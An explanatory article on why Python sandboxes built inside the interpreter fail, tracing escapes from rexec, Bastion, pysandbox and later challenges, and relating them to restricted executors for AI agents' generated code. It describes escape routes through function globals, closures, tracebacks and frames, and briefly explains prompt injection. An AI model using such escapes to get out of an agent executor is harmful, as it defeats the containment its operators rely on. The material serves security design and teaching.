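# Why sandboxes written inside Python keep failing: from rexec to restricted agent executors

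## Running untrusted Python code inside the interpreter

Some programs have to run Python code that their developers didn't write. A website may let visitors type in formulas. An AI agent, which is a language model that works through a task in steps using software tools, may write a short script for each step. The developers usually want to allow some operations, such as arithmetic, and forbid others, such as opening files. An *in-language sandbox* tries to enforce these limits through the Python interpreter or a library, in the same process as the host program (the program that runs the code). Python's standard library once included such a sandbox, rexec. Python's developers disabled it in version 2.3 because of what *Restricted Execution*, in the Python documentation, calls "known and not readily fixable security holes". Programmers have since built other sandboxes and escaped from those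 too, largely because of how Python organises a running program.

Code is *untrusted* if there is no reason to rely on its author, human or model, even if that author is not hostile. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, a 2025 guide to the agent library smolagents, lists four ways model-written code can do harm. The model may make a mistake, or someone may have compromised it. An agent that browses the web may open a page containing a *prompt injection*, which is a set of instructions hidden in material the model reads to steer what it does or writes. If the public can talk to the agent, a visitor can also craft input to steer it. Hugging Face rates the risk of a mistake as low and that of a compromised model as extremely low, provided the model is well known and comes from a secure provider, but gives no estimate for prompt injection or hostile visitors.

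A developer may intend a restriction as a *guard rail*, which prevents accidents but isn't meant to stop an attacker, or as a *security boundary*, which is meant to stop someone who is deliberately trying to get past it. Removing the name `open` works well enough as a guard rail, because a model that writes `open("notes.txt")` in routine code gets an error and tries something else. But someone who knows Python well and wants the file will look for another way to reach the same function.

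### What a running Python program contains

The standard implementation of Python is CPython, a large C program. CPython parses source text into a *syntax tree* (or AST, for abstract syntax tree), which represents the program's structure. In the tree for `2 + 3 * 4`, the top node is an addition, with the number 2 on one side and a multiplication on the other. CPython then compiles the tree into bytecode, its internal instruction format, and executes the bytecode. A sandbox can reject or alter the tree before compilation, carry out the tree's operations itself so that CPython never runs the code directly, or leave execution to CPython and limit the names that the code can use.

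Everything a Python program handles is an object, including numbers, lists, functions, classes and modules. Even code is an object, according to the Python documentation's *Data model*. Objects have attributes, which a programmer writes with a dot. For example, `z.real` is the real part of the complex number `z`. Many attributes hold plain data like this, but others link to further objects, and a few of those links matter a great deal for sandboxing.

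A function has a link to the global names of the module that defines it. Since Python 3.10 it also has one to its *builtins*, the functions and types that Python makes available without an import, such as `open` and `len`. A contributor to the Python forum discussion *Painful details of variable scope mixed with classes* wrote that a function "always uses the same builtins and globals", wherever the call comes from. Ordinary programs depend on this, because a helper function that reads a settings file must work even when the module calling it doesn't handle files itself. For the same reason, the helper works when called by code that has no `open` of its own.

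Modules persist in a similar way. According to the Python documentation's *The import system*, an `import` statement searches for a module, loading it if necessary, and binds the result to a name. The loaded module then stays in a table called `sys.modules`, where later imports find it. Deleting the table entry may not destroy the module, because other modules can still hold references to it. A typical host program has already loaded its own modules for files, networking and the operating system before any untrusted code arrives, and a ban on importing those modules does not remove them from memory.

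While a function runs, the interpreter keeps a *frame*, a record of that call that links to the function's variables and the caller's frame. Debuggers and error reports need this information, and Python also makes it available to ordinary programs. Yee's documentation for *inspect*, a standard module for examining live objects, lists these links. A frame leads to local names, global names, builtins and the calling frame, and tracebacks, generators and coroutines have attributes that lead to frames. A program's ability to inspect its own objects, classes, functions and call stack while it runs is called *introspection*.

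The objects in a running program, and the attributes and references that link them, form its *object graph*. An object is *reachable* for a piece of code if the code can get to it from the objects the host gave it, using only operations the host allows. A list of permitted names sets where the code starts in this graph, but how far it can get from there depends on the links.

### A calculator service, built two ways

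Suppose a website offers a calculator that accepts Python expressions. The in-language version runs them inside the web server's process with Python's `eval` function, which evaluates a string as Python code and takes an optional dictionary of global names. CPython looks for the builtins under the `__builtins__` entry in that dictionary, so the host can supply an empty table there and add `sqrt` and a few other functions by hand. A visitor can then calculate `sqrt(2) * 10`, but typing `open("notes.txt")` gives an error because the name `open` doesn't exist.

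That design relies on `__builtins__`, which the Python documentation's *Execution model* tells users not to touch and describes as "strictly an implementation detail". *Running Untrusted Python Code*, a programmer's account of a sandbox for a side project, treats removing builtins as a common mistake because introspection can recover them.

The side project took the other route, *external isolation*, which confines the whole Python process from outside, using something such as the operating system kernel, a container or a virtual machine. A calculator built this way starts a second Python process for each request. The new process starts with ordinary permissions, places limits on itself that it cannot revoke, and only then runs the visitor's code. The main limit is seccomp, a Linux kernel filter on system calls (the requests through which a process gets anything from the operating system).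 The filter lets the process write to its two output streams, which are already open, and answers forbidden calls with "operation not permitted". The visitor has all of Python and can call `open`, but the kernel returns an error. Searching the object graph does not help, because every way to open a file ends in the same system call, and the host's objects are in a different process.

The two calculators also differ in their *trusted computing base*, which is all the code that must be free of exploitable faults for a security claim to hold. For the first calculator, this includes the interpreter. *Running Untrusted Python Code* quotes pysandbox's author, who abandoned that in-language sandbox and counted more than 126,000 lines of C in just two source directories of Python 3.4. For the second calculator, the trusted computing base is the kernel and the filter. The kernel is also a large program,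 and the side project's author says a virtual machine would be safer and expects somebody to find a hole. But escaping the second calculator requires a fault in the kernel or a gap in the filter, while escaping the first may require only a documented Python feature that the sandbox's designer overlooked.

Moving the visitor's code to another thread would not turn the first design into the second, because threads share all the resources of their process. Moving it to a second interpreter in the same process, which Python also supports, would not either. The second interpreter has its own module table, but it shares the process's memory, file handles, sockets and environment variables.

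### Four things to protect

A sandbox may have to protect the host's files, its network access, the secrets in its memory (passwords, access tokens, other customers' data), and its processor time and memory. A design can protect some of these but not others.

Even if the first calculator restricted names perfectly, it could still be attacked with arithmetic, which it exists to allow. The size of Python's integers is limited only by the available memory, so a short expression made of nested powers can keep the processor busy and fill the memory. The files would be safe, but the web server would stop responding because the calculator runs in the same process. Counting operations would be a poor defence, because a single exponentiation can be enough.

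External isolation is not enough by itself either. A system-call filter cannot stop an endless loop, so the side project adds an external two-second timeout and separate caps on processor time, virtual memory and output size. Its author suspects that an important limit is still missing. Monty, an interpreter for a subset of Python that the software company Pydantic wrote from scratch for model-written code, has similar limits. *pydantic-monty investigation* (Willison, 2026), for which a coding agent examined Monty, describes settings including separate limits on duration, memory, number of allocations and recursion depth.

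Code can fill a disk without breaking any import rule. Hugging Face gives the example of a host that permits an image library, which a loop could use to save thousands of pictures.

Secrets raise a different difficulty because isolated code sometimes needs them. In the simpler remote mode that Hugging Face's 2025 guide describes, the code the agent generates runs on a rented machine, and the credentials stay on the developer's machine, where that code can't steal them. This mode fails for systems of several agents, because calling another agent requires a model, and the model requires a token. The guide works around this by running the whole agent on the remote machine and passing the token in. The developer's files are as safe as before, but the token is now in the environment where the generated code runs.

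### Why developers keep wanting the in-language kind

Speed is the reason people mention most readily. Pydantic puts Monty's start time at 0.004 milliseconds, against 195 for a Docker container and a second or more for a hosted sandbox service. Monty runs inside the host's process, so it has nothing to boot. These are a vendor's figures for a tiny program, which took 4.8 milliseconds with Monty's type checking switched on. Hosted services are also getting faster. Hugging Face's *Python code executors* reports that one provider, Blaxel, can wake a hibernating virtual machine in under 25 milliseconds. Still, on Pydantic's numbers, a service that started a fresh container for each of a thousand formulas would spend over three minutes just starting containers.

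Portability matters at least as much to someone who publishes a library. The seccomp filter works only on Linux, so a developer who also wants to support macOS and Windows has to find, configure and test a different mechanism on each, or require every user to install Docker. In Pydantic's words, "Every OS has different isolation primitives." An in-language sandbox is installed with the package and runs wherever the package runs. It needs no cloud account, and a security team has no outside supplier to approve.

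Object sharing is the hardest advantage of running code inside the interpreter to replace. Code in the host's process can take a table, an image or an open browser session from the host, change it and hand it back. To pass an object between processes, a program has to convert it to bytes and rebuild it on the other side. The remote executors in smolagents do this with JSON, a text format for simple data, and raise an error for any object they can't convert. A legacy option falls back on pickle, Python's own format, which covers far more types. But loading pickled data can run arbitrary code, so a host that loads it from the sandbox gives untrusted code a way to run in the host's process.

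The in-language design lets the host share objects directly with untrusted code, which is convenient but also dangerous, because each shared object gives the code another starting point for exploring the object graph. Monty's developers mostly gave up this convenience. In their browser example, the real page object stays on the host's side under an ID, and the generated code receives a simplified copy whose methods call back to the host. They describe the arrangement as uglier than it should be and plan to replace it.

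Agents have renewed the demand for a safe way to run untrusted Python. In ordinary tool calling, a model names one function and its arguments, then waits for the result before naming the next. A model that writes code can nest calls, loop over results and keep an image in a variable. Pydantic lists Cloudflare, Anthropic and Hugging Face among the companies with systems of this kind, all of which need somewhere safe to run the model's code. In Pydantic's own demonstration, which compares the weather in London and Paris, tool calling took four exchanges with the model and 12.2 seconds, and cost 1.9 cents. A single script took two exchanges and 9.1 seconds, and cost 1.7 cents. Pydantic calls the saving modest and expects more from harder tasks. Nearly all of the saving comes from writing code rather than from running it in-process, since starting a Docker container would have used up only about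 0.2 of the 3.1 seconds saved. For an agent that waits several seconds for each reply from a model, portability and shared objects are better reasons to run code in-process than start time.

Several agent frameworks therefore include a *restricted local executor*, which runs model-written Python in the host's own process under added rules. Some of these rules use a *blocklist*, which forbids certain names and allows everything else. Stricter rules use an *import allowlist*, which names the only modules the code may import. For example, the smolagents executor allows imports from a short default list that includes `math` and `datetime`, and any other import fails unless the developer has authorised the module.

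## Why limiting imports does not limit what code can reach

An import allowlist restricts only the `import` statement. Untrusted code can also obtain new objects by reading attributes, looking things up in dictionaries and calling functions. A test of whether a sandbox protects something has to cover all of these operations.

Let *S* be the set of objects that the host gives the untrusted code, and let *R(S)* contain *S* and every object the code can obtain by repeatedly applying permitted operations, starting from *S*. The sandbox is secure only if *R(S)* contains no dangerous object. Which objects are dangerous depends on what the host wants to protect. A function that opens any path is dangerous if the host wants to protect files, and a string that contains a password is dangerous by itself if the host wants to protect secrets.

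A sandbox can meet this condition and still fail. A permitted function may delete a file each time it runs, and a long calculation can use up the processor without reaching anything new. But if *R(S)* contains a function that can open any file, the sandbox does not protect the files.

*R(S)* consists of the objects in *S* and every object that code can produce from them by repeatedly applying permitted operations. Adding an object to *S* or permitting another operation can enlarge *R(S)* but never shrink it. An import allowlist removes most of the objects that importing could add, but it doesn't restrict the other operations.

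### An invented example with six objects

Suppose a company lets an agent write short scripts about its invoices and forbids all imports. The host gives each script a list called `invoices` and a helper function called `total`, which adds up the list with tax. A programmer wrote `total` in a file named `reports.py`. That file also imports a module named `storage`, because other functions in it save reports to disk. The graph has six objects:

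- `invoices`, a list of amounts with no links to the other five
- `total`, which links to *G*
- *G*, the global names of `reports.py`, which links to `total`, `TAX_RATE` and `storage`
- `TAX_RATE`, a number
- `storage`, a module, which links to `open_file`
- `open_file`, a function that opens any file on the machine

Here *S* contains `invoices` and `total`. If a script may follow any link, the rounds go like this:

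| Round | New objects | Link that leads to them |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `invoices`, `total` | The host supplies them |
| 1 | *G* | From a function to its globals |
| 2 | `TAX_RATE`, `storage` | From globals to their entries |
| 3 | `open_file` | From a module to its contents |
| 4 | None | |

*R(S)* contains all six objects, so the sandbox fails even though the script imported nothing. `reports.py`, which is exempt from the import ban, did the importing before the script ran.

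If the sandbox refuses to let scripts read the link from `total` to *G*, the first round adds nothing, so *R(S)* contains only `invoices` and `total`, and the condition holds. `total` still works because CPython follows the link internally when it runs the function. The host therefore cannot delete the link and can only hide it from scripts.

But if a script calls `total` on a list that contains a word, the addition fails and Python raises an exception. The exception leads to the frame of the failed call, and the frame leads to *G*. If the sandbox hasn't hidden those links too, `open_file` is back in *R(S)*. The host has to block every path to *G*, because a script can reach `open_file` through any path left open.

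What code can reach depends on how functions behave as well as on the links between objects, since a function can act as a gatekeeper. If `total` read the current tax rate from one fixed file, scripts could use it without gaining the power to open other files. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro object to analyses of access control that consider only the arrangement of the access graph and ignore such mechanisms. But a gatekeeper works only if its callers can't look inside it, and Python code can inspect the functions it calls.

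### Where the links are in a real program

Every Python object links to its class, and each class links to the classes it inherits from, up to `object`, from which all other classes descend. According to the Python documentation, each class also keeps a list of its immediate subclasses and has a method that returns those still in existence. A script can therefore start at any object, such as the number 3, follow the links up to `object`, and then go down to classes that the host defined for its own use, perhaps for files or network connections. This works even if the host supplies no objects, because the script can write its own numbers and strings.

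Genellina (2007) explained on a Python mailing list why rexec was still insecure, and gave the list of a class's subclasses as an example of a feature that is handy for programmers but bad for sandboxes. Code can also call a class to make new objects, and one escape from rexec used this to get around a read-only rule for files.

Every function written in Python has a link to its module's globals, like the one exploited in the invented example. A function defined inside another function can also use the outer function's variables. Python stores these in the inner function's *closure*, where other code can read and even change them. Ivan Krstić demonstrated the risk in a discussion that Python's creator, van Rossum (2009), started on the developers' mailing list. He gave untrusted code a function that returned only a hash (a scrambled fingerprint) of a password. The code could still read the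 password from the function's closure, unless the host had first applied a patch that hid the closure.

Any code can reach the functions that called it by causing an error and catching it. While Python looks for a handler, it builds a *traceback*, with an entry for each call the error passes through, and attaches it to the exception. Each entry refers to a frame, and each frame refers to its caller's frame. Since a function in the host started the untrusted code, the code can follow these references to the host's own frames and reach their variables and global names. *The pysandbox project is broken* (Stinner, 2013) lists this among the escapes from pysandbox, which Stinner wrote.

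A Python module stores each module it imports in its dictionary of names, so code that can reach an allowed module can also reach that module's imports, and their imports in turn. Hugging Face gives `random._os` as an example. Python's `random` module imports `os`, which provides operating-system functions, under the name `_os`. The underscore marks the name as private by convention, but Python doesn't enforce this. A developer who authorises `random` is probably thinking of random numbers, but `os` can start programs and delete files. The smolagents executor checks for this case and raises an error.

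A sandbox could instead supply a copy of each allowed module and leave out the modules inside it. In *Challenge*, Ribbens (2016) invited Python's developers to break his experimental sandbox, which did this and also replaced the functions with proxies, small functions that call the originals. This closes the route from `random` to `os`. But a proxy is also a Python function, so it has a link to the globals of the module that defines it. Victor Stinner later used such a link to reach the real builtins.

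Some routes need no introspection. Chris Angelico, who tested the same sandbox, noticed that Python's `decimal` module has a public function that returns the current settings for decimal arithmetic. The host used the same settings object, so confined code could have changed the host's decimal arithmetic. Ribbens responded by removing `decimal` from the allowlist of 24 modules. Angelico also put his own file, named after an allowed module, in the working directory. The sandbox imported it, because an import allowlist contains only names and Python decides which file a name refers to. Ribbens answered that anyone who can create such files has already compromised the host's own imports. That is a fair reply for a calculator, but less so for an agent allowed to save files in its working directory.

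### Why a filter on names misses some of them

Many of the dangerous links have names that start with an underscore, so one simple defense is to filter out those names. Ribbens's sandbox parsed untrusted code into a syntax tree and refused to run it if any variable or attribute had such a name. It also rejected two names that lead to a generator's frame and code, and withheld several builtins, including `open` and `type`.

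The first escape took about an hour and used no attributes. Ribbens had left in `exec`, a builtin that runs a string as Python code. Like `eval`, it accepts a table of global names, and if the table has no entry for the builtins, Python adds the ordinary ones. The confined code could use this to restore the builtins the host had removed. A permitted call had therefore added new objects to *R(S)* without following a link. Ribbens fixed this by forbidding the table argument.

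A deeper problem is that a program can read an attribute without naming it in the usual place. Each of these pieces of Python reads the harmless attribute `real` of a complex number `z`:

| Code | Where the name `real` is before the program runs |
|---|---|
| `z.real` | In an attribute node of the syntax tree |
| `f"{z.real}"` | In an attribute node, since the parser treats the part in braces as code |
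| `"{0.real}".format(z)` | Inside a string |
| `getattr(z, "re" + "al")` | Nowhere, since the program joins the two halves when it runs |
| `case complex(real=r):` | In a pattern node, as a plain string |

A filter that examines attribute nodes catches only the first two. It could also search all strings for forbidden names, but this would reject harmless text and still miss names that the program builds while running. A sandbox can instead check each name when it is looked up, for instance by replacing `getattr` with a guarded version. RestrictedPython relies mainly on these run-time guards.

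Ribbens had replaced `getattr` with a guarded version, but Stinner got past it with an allowed library function that copies attributes from one object to another and takes their names as strings. Because the function belonged to the standard library, it used the real `getattr`. Stinner passed it a forbidden name, collected the value, and wrote a file on the host's disk. The filter had correctly checked every attribute in Stinner's code, but the forbidden lookup happened inside the library function.

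In *Challenge*, Stinner (2016) described another way to reach an object's attributes. Most objects written in Python keep their attributes in a dictionary, and code that obtains the dictionary can look up an attribute as a key, without a dot or an attribute node in the syntax tree. Ribbens agreed that a function returning such a dictionary would defeat his sandbox, but asked whether confined code could get hold of one.

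String formatting caused more disagreement. Stinner had shown that a format string could display an object's class, though he admitted that this was not a full escape. Ribbens had already considered it and saw no vulnerability, because formatting returns a text description of an object, not the object itself. He has a point if the host only has files to protect. Secrets are different, because an attacker needs only the text of a secret, and a format string can follow several attributes in a row to reach it. If the host supplies an object that leads to its settings, and the settings include an access token, the formatted text can contain the token.

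### New versions of Python add new links

The second escape from Ribbens's sandbox came half an hour after the first. Ribbens had forbidden the attribute that exposes the frame of a *generator*, a function that pauses between results and keeps its frame while it waits. But Python 3.5 had added new syntax for *coroutines*, which also pause and keep their frames, and the attribute that exposes those frames has a different name. Marcin Kościelnicki used it to reach the host's frames. Ribbens had never used Python 3.5 and could find no documentation for the attribute. He added it to his list of forbidden names but misspelled it, as Stinner pointed out three days later.

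Ribbens thought that the misspelling made no difference, because by then he had also forbidden the attributes of frames themselves. This was a better restriction, since a frame is of little use to code that can't read anything from it, however the code reached it. He eventually banned any name beginning with an underscore or with `f_`, the prefix that Python gives to frame attributes. Python 3.14 added a link from a frame to the generator or coroutine that owns it, named `f_generator`. The 2016 rule would block this name, which a list of individual names from 2016 would have missed.

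Prefix checks do not help when Python gains a new way to read attributes. The last row of the table above uses the `match` statement, which was added in Python 3.10. A filter written for earlier versions has no check for pattern nodes, so it allows the attribute access unless it rejects every node type it doesn't recognise.

Python's developers had anticipated this trouble. In the 2009 discussion, a programmer named Tav proposed a six-line patch he believed was the minimum needed to secure the interpreter. It hid two attributes in Python 2.5, and he noted that Python 2.6 would need a third. Benjamin Peterson, replying to van Rossum, asked who would maintain such a patch as the language changed, since changes would "surely introduce new subtle ways to circumvent the guard". Tav offered to do it himself, but he could only guard against features he knew about, and the coroutine case shows how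 a sandbox's author can miss one.

### Would an allowlist of attributes close the set?

One objection is that all these failures come from blocklists. *Python jails* (Stinner, 2011) describes pysandbox as having an allowlist for builtins and a blocklist for object attributes. In *Add a frozendict builtin type* (2012), Stinner conceded that with a design based mostly on a blocklist, "any omission would lead to a vulnerability". An omission from an allowlist breaks a script instead, and when someone complains, the developer decides whether to add the missing name. New features stay unavailable until someone has reviewed them.

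Ribbens described his method as starting from a small language and adding to it. When another participant pointed out that he was extending a list of forbidden names, he replied that nobody could list in advance every variable name a program might use. That is true of variables, because the script's author invents their names, but Python itself defines the attributes of strings, lists and numbers. A sandbox could therefore list the attributes that code may read on each type and refuse the rest.

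D'Aprano (2016), in *Challenge*, made the best case for this. Stinner had argued that merely allowing strings exposes more than 20,000 lines of C code. D'Aprano replied that confined code cannot call arbitrary lines of C. It can call string methods, and somebody could audit all 44 whose names lacked a leading underscore. `isdigit`, which checks whether a string consists of digits, may use any part of the system internally, but it returns only true or false to the caller. *R(S)* likewise grows by what an operation returns, not by what it uses internally. The size of the C code still matters because, as D'Aprano mentioned, a bug in it might let a string method crash the program or run an attacker's machine code, and no list of attributes prevents that. Serhiy Storchaka had already crashed CPython from within Ribbens's restrictions with a long chain of nested iterators.

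Strings are the easy part of such an audit, but the list must also cover every other type in *R(S)*, including exceptions, functions and generators, and everything that the permitted modules and the host supply. It has to go by type as well as by name, because `save` may be harmless on one object and write to disk on another. Some methods call functions that their caller provides, so an auditor must consider what those functions will receive. The checks have to apply to every form of lookup in the table above, including lookups that library functions perform for the script. Operators need checking too, because they let code run methods that it never names. According to the Python documentation, `x[i]` is roughly a call to a special method of `x`'s class.

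Allowlists also restrict ordinary programs. An allowlist has to forbid general string formatting and `getattr`, or replace them with restricted versions. Ribbens at first banned the `with` statement, which programmers use to make sure that a file gets closed, because the object that manages the block receives a traceback if something goes wrong. His sandbox let scripts import `fractions` but withheld the `Fraction` class, the main reason to import it, because his copying code didn't recognise this unusual kind of class. Stinner had to stop pysandbox's users from deleting dictionary keys because an attacker could have deleted entries that the sandbox relied on. A library for tables or images may have hundreds of attributes, and someone would have to review each one before programs could use it.

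Even after a careful audit, it is hard to show that no path exists. When Ribbens asked whether anyone could actually obtain an attribute dictionary, Angelico (2016) replied in *Challenge*, "Can you prove that we cannot?" Ribbens objected that nobody proves browser sandboxes for JavaScript secure either, yet people use them every day. The comparison is less favourable to Python than it looks, because JavaScript itself has no function for opening files. A browser therefore starts with a language that can't reach them and adds what web pages need. Major browsers also isolate pages externally, by running them in processes that the operating system restricts.

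A closed set is possible if the language is small enough. When the other participants pressed him, Ribbens gave as his minimum a language of expressions only, with no builtins, lambdas or generators. Angelico suggested restricting it further to numbers, operators and the functions of the `math` module, with no attribute access. In that language, every permitted operation on a number gives another number or an error that the code cannot catch, so *R(S)* contains no route to a file. Angelico thought this useful and safe. Stinner replied that a programmer who wants so little could write a calculator from scratch, without CPython's evaluator, and could then also limit the size of the numbers.

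## Restricted namespaces: rexec and Bastion

A language with only numbers and `math` functions is safe because it leaves out nearly all of Python. Python's developers had earlier tried something more ambitious with rexec, which ran ordinary programs, with classes, functions and imports, in the host's own interpreter. Its best-known use was in Grail, a web browser written in Python that ran *applets*, small programs supplied by web pages. According to the manual page for *rexec*, it was the foundation of Grail's applet support, and Grail could import an applet from a web address. An applet can come from a stranger, so Grail needed a security boundary and not just a guard rail.

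### The padded cell

The Python documentation compares the arrangement to a padded cell. Trusted code, called the *supervisor*, builds the cell and runs the untrusted code inside it:

1. The supervisor creates an `RExec` object, which holds the rules and the cell's own table of modules.
2. The `RExec` object gives the cell an altered set of builtins. The name `open` now leads to a method called `r_open`, and import statements go through `r_import`.
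3. The supervisor passes the untrusted program to `r_exec`, which runs it in the cell.
4. If the program imports a module that the rules don't permit, `r_import` raises an error. If it opens a file, `r_open` lets it read any file but not write to one.

The replacements have the usual names, so an applet's author can write normal Python. To apply different rules, a supervisor can define a subclass of `RExec` with its own version of `r_open`. Cells can be nested, and an inner cell never has more privileges than the cell around it.

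The default rules combine a blocklist with several allowlists:

| Part of Python | Kind of rule | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Builtins | Blocklist | Forbids the standard `open`, `reload` and `__import__` |
| Modules built into the interpreter | Allowlist | Permits 18, including `math`, `time` and `struct` |
| Contents of `os` | Allowlist | Permits 15 names, such as `listdir` and `getpid` |
| Contents of `sys` | Allowlist | Permits 7 names, such as `version` and `exit` |

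The manual page's reason for the short blocklist is that "by far the majority of built-in functions are harmless", which was fair for functions like `len`. The developers also promised to add any dangerous new builtin to the list, but untrusted code could use it until somebody recognised the danger.

The allowlist of 18 modules applied only to modules built into the interpreter. The default settings also let the cell load Python source files and C extensions from the host's normal search path. They excluded precompiled Python files because an attacker could forge one and leave it on the disk, perhaps through a public upload directory.

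Even if all of this had worked perfectly, rexec would have protected the host only partly. It was designed to stop untrusted code from writing files or using network sockets. The code could still read any file that the host process could read, including files containing passwords, and according to Python's manual page, rexec did nothing about excessive memory or processor use. The code could also shut down the host by raising the exception that ends a Python program, unless the supervisor caught it.

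### How CPython recognised restricted code

Restricting the available names was not enough, because the cell and the supervisor shared one object graph. In the invented invoice example, a script escaped through `total.func_globals`, the Python 2 attribute that links a function to its module's globals. CPython therefore had a *restricted mode* that blocked access to `func_globals` and certain other attributes.

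CPython treated code as trusted if it used the interpreter's standard table of builtins, and as restricted if it used any other table. It checked this with a single comparison between a frame's builtins and the interpreter's, which Autodesk's *python-2.7.6/include/frameobject.h File Reference* reproduces. Restricted code got an error when it tried to read `func_globals`, or the `__dict__` attribute in which classes and instances keep their contents. The C code for each kind of object made these checks, and an entry in Python's *CVS*, the developers' record of source changes, contains the check for functions.

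This arrangement let trusted helpers work normally. When code in the cell called `total`, the new frame used the builtins of `total`'s own module, so restricted mode did not apply to it. But CPython checked only the code performing an operation, not its caller. If untrusted code could get a trusted function to read a forbidden attribute and return the value, CPython would allow the read.

Any change to the builtins table turned restricted mode on, even without rexec. In *RuntimeError*, Bethard (2005) gave `eval` a table without builtins, tried to read a function's globals, and got the error "restricted attribute". He had to ask on a mailing list what it meant. So a calculator built on `eval` in Python 2 would have had some protection its developer might not have known about.

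Restricted mode hid only a few links, so a supervisor needed another way to hide the rest of a shared object's attributes. Python's *Bastion* module did this by wrapping the object in a stand-in. When code tried to read an attribute of the stand-in, Bastion passed the attribute's name to a filter function. If the filter returned true, a helper function fetched the value from the real object. The default filter refused names that began with an underscore. Bastion was safe only with rexec, because the stand-in was an ordinary Python object, and code that could inspect its helper function could find the real object.

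### What Python 2.2 changed

Before version 2.2, Python treated built-in types, such as strings and files, differently from classes that programmers wrote. Version 2.2 began to merge the two. Programmers could now write *new-style classes*, which descend from `object` as built-in types do, and could subclass built-in types. Many built-in types also became constructors, so calling the file type, for instance, opened a file.

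That gave restricted code a way around the read-only rule. A program in the cell could open a file for reading, which `r_open` allowed, and then get the object's type. In Python 2.2 this was the real file type, whose constructor could open any file for writing. In terms of the reachability condition, the change added a dangerous object to *R(S)* by linking to it from a harmless one.

Peters (2001) recorded in *CVS* that `rexec.py` could close only part of this hole. He added `file` to the forbidden builtins, which made four, although the manual page still lists three. But code could still reach the type through a file object, so he reported a further fix in the C code for files.

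The developers were still discussing the problem two years later. Michael Chermside suggested that when restricted code tried to read a file's class, it should get a stand-in that could only be used to check whether two types are the same. Van Rossum (2003), in *open == file considered harmful*, answered that programs read an object's class "for all sorts of reasons". Another option was to make the file constructor refuse to work in restricted mode, but van Rossum expected this to leave the same kind of hole as other built-in operations that checked the mode.

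The ability to extend strings caused another problem. In November 2002, a developer who had planned to reinvent rexec followed a suggestion to audit it instead, and immediately reported what he called a major problem. A read-only version of `open` has to compare the requested mode with the permitted ones, but untrusted code could now define its own string type with a comparison method that always reported a match. The supervisor's check called this method and approved the request. The real `open` then used the string's actual characters, which specified write access. In *Restricted interpreter*, Van Rossum (2002) asked the developer to collect such cases in the bug tracker and said patches would be welcome.

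On 14 December 2002, Samuele Pedroni reported a more general failure in *known obvious thing or bug (rexec)?* (Pedroni, 2002). Restricted mode was supposed to prevent code from modifying classes, but CPython blocked a change to an old-style class and allowed the same change to a new-style one. If a host shared a new-style `Account` class with a method for checking balances, restricted code could replace that method, and the host would then call the replacement and rely on its answer. Two days later, Pedroni explained that basically none of the checks for old-style classes applied to new-style ones. *Metaclasses*, which are classes whose instances are themselves classes, would complicate adding those checks.

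### The decision to disable both modules

Van Rossum (2002) replied in the same thread that a fix for Pedroni's example would probably be simple, but that he was increasingly inclined to remove rexec because it was "never going to be safe". When Gustavo Niemeyer asked whether he meant the module or all of the restricted features, van Rossum said both. He feared that someone would rely on them to protect real data and have their site broken into. He added that people still found holes in Java's security features, which had received far more scrutiny.

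Van Rossum had been advising people not to trust rexec for some time. In August 2002 somebody had reported that untrusted code could defeat it by deleting `__builtins__` from its global names, the entry CPython used to recognise restricted code. In *Security hole in rexec?*, van Rossum (2002) said the developers had known about this for a while. His correspondent objected that the developers were warning each other privately while the public manual strongly implied that rexec was safe. The correspondent drafted a warning, van Rossum agreed to it, and nearly the same words are still on the manual page.

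The argument resumed on 6 January 2003, when van Rossum proposed deleting `rexec.py` from the coming releases. Raymond Hettinger replied that it was still useful for preventing accidental access in programs that use Python as a scripting language. Van Rossum (2003) objected in *Cross compiling* that keeping the module, even with a warning, would be "an invitation for disasters".

Pedroni asked whether Bastion should go too, and what untrusted code could do with a Bastion around an empty object. Van Rossum said that he didn't know and didn't want to have to worry about it. Pedroni (2003) replied in *Bastion too* that it could do "everything". Untrusted code could alter the stand-in so that Bastion's own code looked up a function's globals for it. Bastion's code was trusted, so CPython permitted the lookup. Pedroni got the ordinary `open` from those globals and opened a file for writing. The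 attack went through the stand-in itself, so the object behind it made no difference.

At 10:38 that morning, US Eastern time, van Rossum (2003) announced in *Bastion too* that he would "sabotage" both modules, and within six minutes he had done so in the development version. His public announcement, *Deleting rexec.py and Bastion.py* (van Rossum, 2003), is dated 11:17. In it, he reported serious security problems starting with Python 2.2, much bigger than the known problems in older versions, and said that the developers lacked the resources to fix them. He urged anyone who relied on the modules to stop immediately.

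Despite the announcement's title, van Rossum kept the files. He said he wanted to preserve the history of changes in case someone "miraculously fixes all the holes". He added a line that raised a `RuntimeError` with the message "This code is not secure in Python 2.2 and 2.3". In the change log for rexec (gvanrossum, 2003, *python/dist/src/Lib rexec.py,1.46,1.47*), the new line is inside the `RExec` constructor, so programs could still import rexec and got the error only when they tried to create a cell. In draft release notes, Andrew Kuchling wrongly predicted that the import itself would fail (akuchling, 2003, *python/dist/src/Doc/whatsnew whatsnew23.tex,1.102,1.103*). Four years later, a user who had imported both modules without trouble asked on a mailing list whether somebody had fixed them.

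Python 2.3 alpha 2 disabled rexec and Bastion on 19 February 2003, according to the change history quoted in *Secure Python* (Lundh, 2006). *RELEASED Python 2.2.3 (final)* (Warsaw, 2003) announced the same change for the older 2.2 series on 30 May, and Kuchling gives 29 July as the release date of Python 2.3. Python 3.0 removed both modules. *PEP 3108* (Cannon, 2007), the proposal that listed the modules to drop, gives the reason as "Modules deemed unsafe". In 2002 Cannon had suggested that someone might rewrite rexec from scratch for Python 3.

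Some users had no easy substitute. On 8 January, in *Whither rexec?*, Kuchling (2003) reported two emails that morning from people who sounded "a bit desperate for alternatives". He thought they could run untrusted code in a *chroot jail*, which confines a Unix process to one part of the file system. Programs that used Bastion to share objects would be harder to adapt, and he thought their developers might have to redesign them so that the jailed code could reach the host's objects only through a socket.

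The database PostgreSQL faced a similar choice. Its PL/Python feature lets users write database functions in Python, and it relied on rexec. Reifschneider warned PostgreSQL's developers in May 2003 in *Expect problems with PL/Python and Python version 2.2.3+ & 2.3+*. One of them, Tom Lane, replied that without rexec, PL/Python would let its users access everything the database server's own account could, which few administrators would accept. Van Rossum answered that they shouldn't trust rexec either. Lane concluded that PostgreSQL would have to reclassify PL/Python as an unrestricted language or remove it.

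### Neglect or a fragile design?

The simplest explanation for the end of rexec is that nobody maintained it. Van Rossum's announcement suggests this, and he told the PostgreSQL developers that nobody had signed up to do the work. Kuchling had cut his guide to restricted execution down to a warning, which Germano (2003), in *Security and the rexec module*, quotes as explaining that nobody had exhaustively audited rexec or updated it for new-style classes. Peters's repair also shows that a developer who noticed a problem could act on it.

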